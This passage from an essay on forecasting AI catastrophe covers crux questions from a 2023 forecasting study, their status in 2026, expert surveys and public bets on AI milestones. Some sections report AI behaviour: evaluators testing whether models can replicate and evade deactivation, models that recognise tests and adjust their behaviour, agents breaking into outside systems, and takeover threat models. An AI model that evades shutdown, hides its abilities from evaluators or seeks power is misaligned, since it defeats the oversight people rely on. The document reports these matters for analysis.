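| Superforecasters reach 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
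| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The question about alignment researchers scored 2.43% of the maximum VOI for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it wouldn't change their forecasts. One skeptic, Gus, wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The question about superforecasters scored 1.15% of the maximum among the skeptics and 0.43% in the concerned group, so the concerned group gave at least some weight to the other side's experts.

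If people whose reasoning the participants trust have changed their minds by 2030, new evidence has probably appeared that would probably persuade the participants too. The participants probably meant this, rather than that they would copy their peers. The two questions are therefore informative but not very helpful as cruxes, since they don't specify what the new evidence would be.

The strongest divergent crux was also about the alignment researchers. The median pair was Riley, who gave a 30% chance of catastrophe, and Claire, who gave one in a billion. (Claire's figure was probably a typing error, since the only skeptic who started there later corrected it to one in a million, but the correction would hardly affect the result.) Riley would drop to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire wouldn't move in either case. Riley gave a 20% chance that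 the researchers would change their minds and Claire gave 1%, for a pooled estimate of about 4.8%. So the researchers will probably stay worried, which would make Riley more worried and widen the gap. The report gives an expected gap of 33.1 points, again translated from the logarithmic score, while a plain weighted average gives 32.9.

Apart from the questions about peers, the groups wanted to know different things. The concerned group's highest-scoring questions were mostly about alignment. The skeptics were more interested in whether technology could kill everyone and whether AI would seek power, for example by changing the result of an election without being told to. Answering one group's questions would often do little to persuade the other. The exact order depends on the measure, though. For the skeptics, the question about evaluators ranked eighth by raw VOI but second by percentage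 of the maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues also identified each person's highest-scoring question. The median score for these questions was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. A skeptic with a 1% forecast would get a score of about 9.5% from an event that had a 20% chance of happening, if it would raise their forecast to 3.4% and its absence would lower it to 0.4%. These scores are probably too high, because choosing the highest of more than 30 rough estimates for each person tends to select overestimates.

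### Questions that scored nothing

VOI can't be negative, so a median of zero means that at least half of a group wouldn't change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the study, includes the example of Eve, a skeptic who gave a 3% chance of catastrophe. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and that a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. When she supposed that both had happened, she still gave a 3% chance of catastrophe.

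Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups:

- Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030?
- Will the US government require testing of AI systems before deployment?
- Will Democrats and Republicans differ at least twofold in how many consider AI a top priority?
- Will AI, working alone, write at least five published review articles and five apps that reach Apple's top ten?
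- Will there be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence?
- Will at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek things like resources and self-preservation?

The two groups disagreed more about mandatory testing than about any other candidate question, but it wasn't a crux. The concerned group's median probability that testing would be required was 80%, and the skeptics' was 10%. The typical member of either group would hold the same view of the risk whether or not the requirement passed, so settling this question wouldn't help settle their disagreement about AI risk.

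Many participants thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. They were also unsure whether it would suggest more danger or less, because AI that produced a boom might be worryingly powerful or reassuringly well controlled.

The same uncertainty affected a stronger version of the question, which asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, while the highest skeptic's forecast was 11.2%. This question scored 8.93% of the maximum for the median concerned participant, much more than any question resolving by 2030. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Xander reasoned that if humanity had survived a year like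 that, AGI must already exist and not have killed everyone. People who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth may therefore be neglecting a second disagreement, about whether such growth would mean a higher or lower risk.

The zeros for instrumental convergence are probably due to the wording. Both groups considered the idea important, and related questions about evaluators and power-seeking scored higher. But Ume, on the concerned side, thought examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley complained that the result depended entirely on who decided what counted.

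### Red flags and green flags

Some events that people would want to know about immediately have low VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a red flag if it would greatly increase someone's forecast of catastrophe and a green flag if it would greatly reduce that forecast, however unlikely the event is.

One red flag for the skeptics was two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would have to kill at least 100,000 or cause $10 billion of damage. If both happened, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median chance they gave this was about 0.25%, so the question had almost no VOI. Large increases have to be unlikely when the starting forecast is so low. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than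 a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The skeptics' green flags were signs of slower progress. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, their median would halve to 0.05%. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower it only to 0.09%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a delay would mainly help by pushing the danger past 2100.

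For the concerned group, a war between major powers was a red flag that would raise the median to 40%. Their strongest green flag was a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. It would lower their median to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change their forecast. The concerned side would choose the panel that judged the solution, which may explain some of this difference. A less obvious green flag, which would lower the concerned median to 8%, was a language model that no prompt could get to describe violence and that was still good at other tasks. The question also required robust theoretical reasons to believe the model would never describe violence, so a yes would mean that researchers had learned a great deal about how such models work.

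### How far to trust the scores

Participants did not directly forecast what they would believe after a no. The researchers calculated it from three other numbers that participants gave, as in Alice's example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for calculating these scores, has one function for people who gave three numbers and another for people who gave all four. The calculation is correct if a person's answers are consistent, but any error in the three numbers carries over into the fourth. If Yael had said 35% instead of 30.5% for the risk after a yes, her calculated forecast after a no would have fallen from 19.4% to 17.3%. This is a serious weakness for the leading convergent crux, because its score comes mostly from the concerned group becoming less worried after a no.

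Some people gave probabilities that contradicted each other. For example, a person who gives an event a 50% chance, and gives catastrophe a 30% chance if that event happens, must put the overall risk of catastrophe at 15% or more. The researchers dropped 13 sets of answers, about 2% of the total, for errors of this kind.

Spending more time on a question could also change the answers considerably. In the ten-minute version of the question about evaluators, the concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40%, and their median forecast of catastrophe after a no was 12%. In the hour-long version, which had slightly different wording, the medians were 25% and 22.8%. The change was even larger for the question about two growing AI disasters. In the quick version, the disasters would raise the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe to 37%, but in the longer version they would lower it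 to 17%. One concerned participant gave a 90% chance of catastrophe after the two disasters and another gave 6%, so the median may not represent anyone's view well.

To see how much the rankings depended on who took part, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters beat each of the others in about three quarters of the samples, but the order of most lower questions was largely noise. They tested VOI this way, but not the finding that one question was best for 49 of the 121 pairs. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because each participant belongs to eleven pairs, so one person's unusual answers can affect many of the results.

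Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. If a question asks whether AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may think of a system defying governments, while a skeptic may think of a trivial case that barely satisfies the rules. The two might respond identically to the same real event even though their forecasts suggest a deep disagreement. The rules for the evaluators' question leave room for this, since a model might evade deactivation by renting computers from several companies and keeping a copy on each, or it might have to break into secure data centers, which would be much harder. The online essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes the related point that people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with, which is hard to discover by giving them all the same questions.

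The scores also don't measure whether an event would increase or reduce the danger. Most participants seem to have considered what the event would imply about the world in 2030. New AI regulations might reduce the risk and still be a bad sign, because governments might pass them only after something frightening had happened.

People may also not know how events will change their forecasts. Members of the concerned group often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them became less worried during the study because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI.

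Finally, the study considered each event separately. If evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, AI is probably also better at writing AI software, so we can't simply add the two scores. The scores also don't show what people would think if several surprising things happened together. So a 5% reduction for the best single question doesn't mean that everything we learn by 2030 will leave 95% of the disagreement in place.

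### Asking experts for better questions

The institute tried another way of finding cruxes in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They then named a reasonably likely event, often one that could happen by 2030, that would change this estimate a lot. Next, they supposed this event had happened and named a later one that would change the estimate again. The result is a *conditional tree*, in which each event leads to further possibilities.

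Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shorter list for careful forecasting. To find questions that would matter to worried experts, the researchers also asked colleagues who knew the experts well to choose on their behalf, but the colleagues did this poorly. For comparison, the researchers had included a few random questions from the bottom half of the rankings, and one of these, about AI systems making purchases on their own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

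According to the superforecasters' answers, the new questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. This was a fairly easy test, because people on those sites choose questions for their interest, not their bearing on extinction. The new questions had also been filtered using the same superforecasters' opinions, while the researchers selected the existing ones mainly for popularity.

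A single person could also strongly affect the scores, because McCaslin and colleagues report means, whereas the 2023 study reports medians. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent many people from voting, traveling, using their money or doing other basic things. It scored 3.55% of the maximum among the eight superforecasters. But one of them thought this had a 0.5% chance and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gave the question a score of 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

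The experts found questions about later decades much more informative. Questions resolving in 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum score, while those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9%. This supports one explanation for the weak cruxes in the 2023 study, which is that 2030 may be too early to learn much about 2100. But the superforecasters showed no clear difference, with averages of 1.2% and 1.5%.

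Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative of these questions, each paired with the question about extinction.

Seven of the superforecasters also forecast combinations of events, which nobody had done in the 2023 study. They considered four events: AI systems restricting people's basic activities, pathogens that could cause extinction becoming cheap and practical, developers shutting down an expensive AI because it sought power, and AI killing more than a million people without an effective response. Each could happen or not, which gave 16 combinations. These skeptics' average forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four events happened and rise to about 10% if all four did. That is still lower than the 16.8% that experts in the same project already forecast on average.

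## Where the 2023 questions stand at the end of 2026

Nearly half the time between the 2023 study and its 2030 deadline has passed. One of the crux questions has almost certainly resolved yes already, and another probably will. Most of the others are still open, partly because such questions can resolve yes on any day but no only at the deadline. Early results will therefore tend to include the surprises but not the things that aren't going to happen.

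The table shows each group's median probability that an event would happen, along with its status in December 2026.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | Met, unless the judges are very strict |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Nearly met |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | Open |
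| Developers try to disable a costly model after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Perhaps half met |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | Not met as intended |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | Not met |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Open, but less likely |
| Median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | Depends on a survey in 2030 |

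### Mathematics

The mathematics question was whether an AI system would be "responsible for the solution" to the Collatz conjecture or to an unsolved problem from either David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each Millennium Prize problem.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is on both lists. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

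OpenAI had already solved another Millennium problem in September. It showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, allow a singularity, in which a tiny part of the fluid starts to move infinitely fast.

Whether either result counts depends on the meaning of "responsible". Rosenberg and colleagues defined it to mean that someone had identified the key pieces of the solution "using prompts to an AI system", as judged by a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers. Alpöge directed much of the work himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and looked for a setting in which two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The definition doesn't require AI to do all the important thinking, so a mathematician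 who found the key steps through months of prompting would seem to satisfy it, though a panel that expected more of the AI might say no.

The panel would also need to know what the key pieces are, which is harder than usual here. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions exceeded 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own check of the proof, has drafted a 265-page guide to it, but according to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. For now, a panel would have to rely heavily on Alpöge's account of who contributed what.

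The Navier–Stokes result raises a similar problem. OpenAI is the paper's only author, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. Quanta Magazine adds that the result relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Still, a panel would have to reject both results to answer no. Later question writers avoided this difficulty. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a regular survey by FRI, asked whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one.

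A yes favors the skeptics' forecast over the concerned group's by 2 to 1, which may surprise people who think skeptics doubt what AI can do. But it shouldn't change either group's views on risk much. The median concerned participant expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no. The median skeptic expected to put it at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no.

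### Forecasting

Another question was whether, in 2030, an AI system would be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on the same 100 questions. Half of those would be on topics with a long history of data, like the price of oil, and half on topics without one, like a close mayoral race in a small town.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports FRI's announcement in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, could write that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

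The 2023 question requires more than matching one good forecaster, since a group's median forecast is usually more accurate than those of its members, as it was in the 2022 tournament. But AI has four more years to improve, so a yes seems very likely.

A yes would favor the concerned group's forecast by about 1.7 to 1 (33% against 19%), nearly cancelling the skeptics' advantage on mathematics. The two questions together would therefore provide very little evidence about which group is better at predicting AI progress. The concerned group's median risk estimate would be 26% after a yes and 21% after a no, and the skeptics' would be 0.20% after a yes and 0.10% after a no.

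### Dangerous abilities

The question about evaluators, the strongest convergent crux in the study, is still open. For the answer to be yes, METR or a project with similar aims would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, based on evidence from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulate them.

One of METR's best-known measures estimates the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a figure of 1.5 hours for April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is fast progress, but a model that can finish a three-hour programming task may not be able to keep a copy of itself running while people try to shut it down.

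Paul Christiano raised a problem with the tests in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. This matters for the crux because most of the expected convergence came from a "no" answer, which would slightly reassure the concerned group. That answer is less reassuring if models can recognize a test and hold back.

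The question about disabling a model has two parts. An AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop has to show "power-seeking behavior", and its developers then have to try to disable or destroy it. Qualifying behaviors include taking over weapons or infrastructure, but also opening a bank account, acquiring a lot of computing power, and hacking, as long as the system does these things autonomously.

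In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had entered outside computer systems. This could satisfy the first part, though a panel might have to decide whether an agent acts autonomously when it breaks into a system while doing a task people gave it.

The second part is harder to satisfy. A developer can respond to a risk by restricting its models. In October, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet, citing "significant risks", according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That changes how the company trains its models but doesn't disable any of them.

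Read literally, however, the question may resolve yes much more easily than it seems. It requires developers to disable the system after it seeks power, but they can do so for any reason, and companies routinely retire old models. If a model hacked something in 2026 and its developer switched it off in 2028 to save money, the question could resolve yes. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 30% if the question resolved yes and about 18% if it resolved no, but a yes reached this way presumably wouldn't make anyone more worried.

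### Rules and pauses

The question about testing was whether the US government would implement "regulation requiring testing of AI systems" before deployment. The wording doesn't specify which systems, who should test them, or what happens if they fail.

The US has no general testing requirement now. On the broadest reading of the question, the answer was yes before the study began, because the Food and Drug Administration already reviewed medical devices that use AI before companies could sell them, but the participants clearly meant something more general. An executive order from October 2023 came closer by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The concerned group's 80% forecast could still turn out to be right, since four years remain.

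Two other questions about US policy show how much small changes can affect the forecasts. Both were based on a list of 12 ideas by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a quick forecast of whether the government would be implementing at least four of the ideas by 2030, the concerned group's median was 65% and the skeptics' was 15%. The hour-long version had more detailed rules and raised the threshold to five ideas. The concerned group's median fell to 36%, but the skeptics' rose to 50% even though the threshold was higher.

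A pause would count only if it was international, enforced, and at least six months long. No such pause has happened, although some prominent people now want AI companies to slow down. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of this work, "I think they should stop that right now." Even if every American company stopped, the question would not resolve yes without an enforced agreement between countries.

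### The experts each side trusted

Christiano was also one of the five alignment researchers in the concerned group's most informative question for 2030, which is whether at least three of them will say their risk estimates have halved.

Christiano is not moving in that direction. He began his first Hinton Lecture by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

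In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and a good deal higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if development doesn't slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate of the takeover risk over three years as nearly 50% if the companies take no proactive steps.

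These figures aren't estimates of existential catastrophe as the 2023 study defined it. Christiano thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die in a takeover, but a takeover that left a few billion people alive under AI control would not meet the study's definition. The question also has no starting figure for any of the five researchers. Someone whose estimate has doubled since 2023 and returns to its 2023 level by 2030 could truthfully say it had halved, though they would be no less worried than they were during the study.

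If Christiano doesn't halve his estimate, at least three of the other four researchers would have to halve theirs. Suppose each researcher had an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least three of the five would is 50%, but the chance that at least three of the other four would is 5/16, or about 31%. In reality, the five are likely to react to the same evidence, so if one doesn't halve their estimate, the others are probably less likely to halve theirs.

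We can estimate what this should do to the concerned group's views. Suppose that a member with the group's median conditional forecasts, 6% if the researchers become less worried and 32.4% if they don't, now lowers the chance of their becoming less worried from 20% to 5%. Their overall forecast of catastrophe goes from

0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 32.4% = 27.1%

to

0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 32.4% = 31.1%

Christiano's statements might therefore add about four percentage points, years before the question resolves. The median skeptic would not change their forecast, so the gap would widen.

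Resolving the skeptics' most informative question requires surveying the 2022 tournament's superforecasters again in 2030. For the answer to be yes, their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 would have to rise about thirteenfold, from 0.38% to 5%.

### Expectations about AI have changed more than forecasts of catastrophe

Since the 2023 participants are anonymous, the best substitute for asking them again is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

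In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without a tournament or moderated calls.

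About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Even so, the superforecasters' most common answer changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

LEAP also asked when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means an AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Despite the article's title, the Forecasting Research Institute does not compare these dates with earlier answers to the same question, so the dates don't show how far the panel's timelines have moved.

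Other evidence suggests that timelines should have become shorter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Forecasters who already expected AGI soon needed to revise their forecasts less. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which uses a model of when AI will take over programming at a leading company, reports only slightly shorter timelines.

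People can come to expect more powerful AI, or expect it sooner, without becoming more worried. In the same LEAP survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive. Only 42% of the public agreed, although they expected AI to matter less.

Newer forecasts of catastrophe are scarce. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites a later LEAP survey in which experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had given 0.35% and 5% to an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity. LEAP has a different and broader group of experts, and its definition of catastrophe may differ too, so the lower figures are poor evidence that experts have become less worried. But they show no rise to match the higher expectations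 of AI's importance. Individual estimates can still be far from the panel's. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%.

This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier conditional forecasts. LEAP's superforecasters now expect AGI well before 2070, if it comes this century. If the tournament's superforecasters now agree and have otherwise kept their views, their forecast should be near the 1% they gave when FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070. To reach the 5% that the crux question requires, they would also have to change their minds about what AGI would do.

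FRI has also started a dashboard, described in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), that combines several AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks every week. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, as the 2023 participants did. These conditional forecasts could eventually show whether risk estimates respond to events as people predicted. However, Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the problems researchers still have to study, because AI's success on ordinary questions may not carry over to it.

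## Public bets

People who answer surveys can revise their numbers quietly, and the participants in the 2023 study did so under false names. A public bet ties a named person to a fixed question, a date and a cost for being wrong. The odds also reveal something about what each side believes. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars should expect to gain only if they think their chance of winning is above

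a / (a + b)

So if Tom puts up $1 against Maya's $3, he presumably thinks he has at least a 25% chance.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known bet between two people who worry about AI came out of the 2021 conversations between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and involved no money. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win gold. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher number and, when he didn't, treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

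Yudkowsky complained that they had ended up with this question only after he had named several things he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. One was ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, which Christiano didn't expect either.

Since both men thought gold was unlikely, neither result could prove one of them right. They used a score measured in bits, which is the log score from the 2023 study with logarithms to base 2. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving twice as much probability to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

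log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits

Christiano would therefore have needed between seven and eight wins like this to make up for one loss, which is fair because he was much more likely to win. He could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, by his own forecast, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits by his. An observer would need 3.3 bits of evidence to trust one forecaster ten times as much as the other. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were exactly right, he would need about 67 independent bets like this to expect a lead that large.

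Christiano originally wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won gold. A reader thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

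He also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. By the arithmetic of conditional forecasts, no gold should have lowered the second number only slightly:

(30% − 0.08 × 50%) / 0.92 = 28.3%

The terms were still open to dispute. Yudkowsky's 16% was for an AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI that existed before the contest. In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a looser version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year. At that 10%, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky only 0.68 bits. Christiano also said the AI had to keep to the students' time limits and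 submit a single answer to each problem, with no partial credit. Its developers couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, but he would accept their own grading if it looked defensible.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that a language model had solved the first five problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The contest's graders checked Google's answers, and three former medalists checked OpenAI's for the company. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with the students' or with each other unless the test conditions were announced beforehand. A team that gets extra time, or whose leader submits only the best of several answers, can do far better than under the normal rules. Christiano had covered both possibilities in his comment.

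The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved yes on December 9, 2025. It required either Yudkowsky or Christiano to acknowledge that an AI had won gold, and Christiano did. Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit on Christiano. By the same scoring, he would have gained 2.8 bits on the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a similar event a 2.3% chance.

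People who bet on the same contest elsewhere could lose money even if they predicted the result correctly. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records a market with more than $1 million in trades, where "yes" shares ended at a tenth of a cent. Under the market's rules, only two official AI prizes counted. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, a requirement Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" in 2021.

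### What the gold medal taught

Christiano had said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. Neither of the models that won gold solved the sixth problem, the hardest under the terms of the bet, so his stated changes of 15 and 20 percentage points are better read as upper limits. His forecasts have since moved much further than that, but by then he had much more evidence than the result of a math contest.

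Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that nobody should have updated much. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, from about 5 for an easy one to 50 for a very hard one. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Any AI with an ability between 25 and 50 would have got the same score, and people already knew that the best systems were in that range. Google had announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and an earlier specialized system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI thinks the main news was the models' reliability, since they had one chance at each problem and wrote five proofs without a gap.

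This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but a weaker one about the bet, because Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, when AI was nowhere near this level. Christiano said before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected. By the time of the result, someone who had followed the field would already have moved most of the way toward Yudkowsky's forecast, so the medal could add only a little evidence.

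The more serious problem is that the question had little to do with what the two men disagreed about. Christiano said so when he posted the question. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and few companies had invested in it, so a sudden success there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields.

Christiano was also wrong about what kind of AI would win gold, which the bet didn't measure. He had thought that if an AI won, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year with a low cutoff, and he doubted that a language model could handle hard combinatorics. General-purpose language models won gold, though they failed to solve a hard combinatorics problem. When the market resolved, one reader of Christiano's post wrote that they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

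### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and called on the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, said this was greatly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven milestones:

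- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test
- gold at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion worth of computing
- a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

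Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by a set date. They offered even odds for the start of 2026, or 3-to-1 odds in their favor for the start of 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the first bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second and put up $1,500 against their $500.

Barnett expected to lose to Helm-Burger, but he took the bet because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Readers complained that people who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to accept either offer, since they would need at least 50% to take the even odds and 75% to take the longer bet. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give two of the milestones a much higher chance. The bet still seems to me an odd test, since Barnett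 could lose it without anyone being in danger.

Readers also pointed out that $500 might matter less to Helm-Burger if he won than it does now, because he would collect only if AI advanced quickly. If a dollar were worth half as much to him then, he would need an 86% chance of winning to break even, instead of 75%. Others questioned the use of robots and cars as tests, since someone who expects an AI to take over by writing better software may not expect it to be able to wash dishes first.

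Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu on December 23, more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett wrote in a retrospective that the bet had been a bad one even for someone with long timelines, though he still thought he had been right about the dishes. When he finally downloaded the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% of them needed only routine calculation. APPS turned out to accept some incorrect programs. He had also forgotten that most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so a car that makes one major mistake in that distance isn't remarkable.

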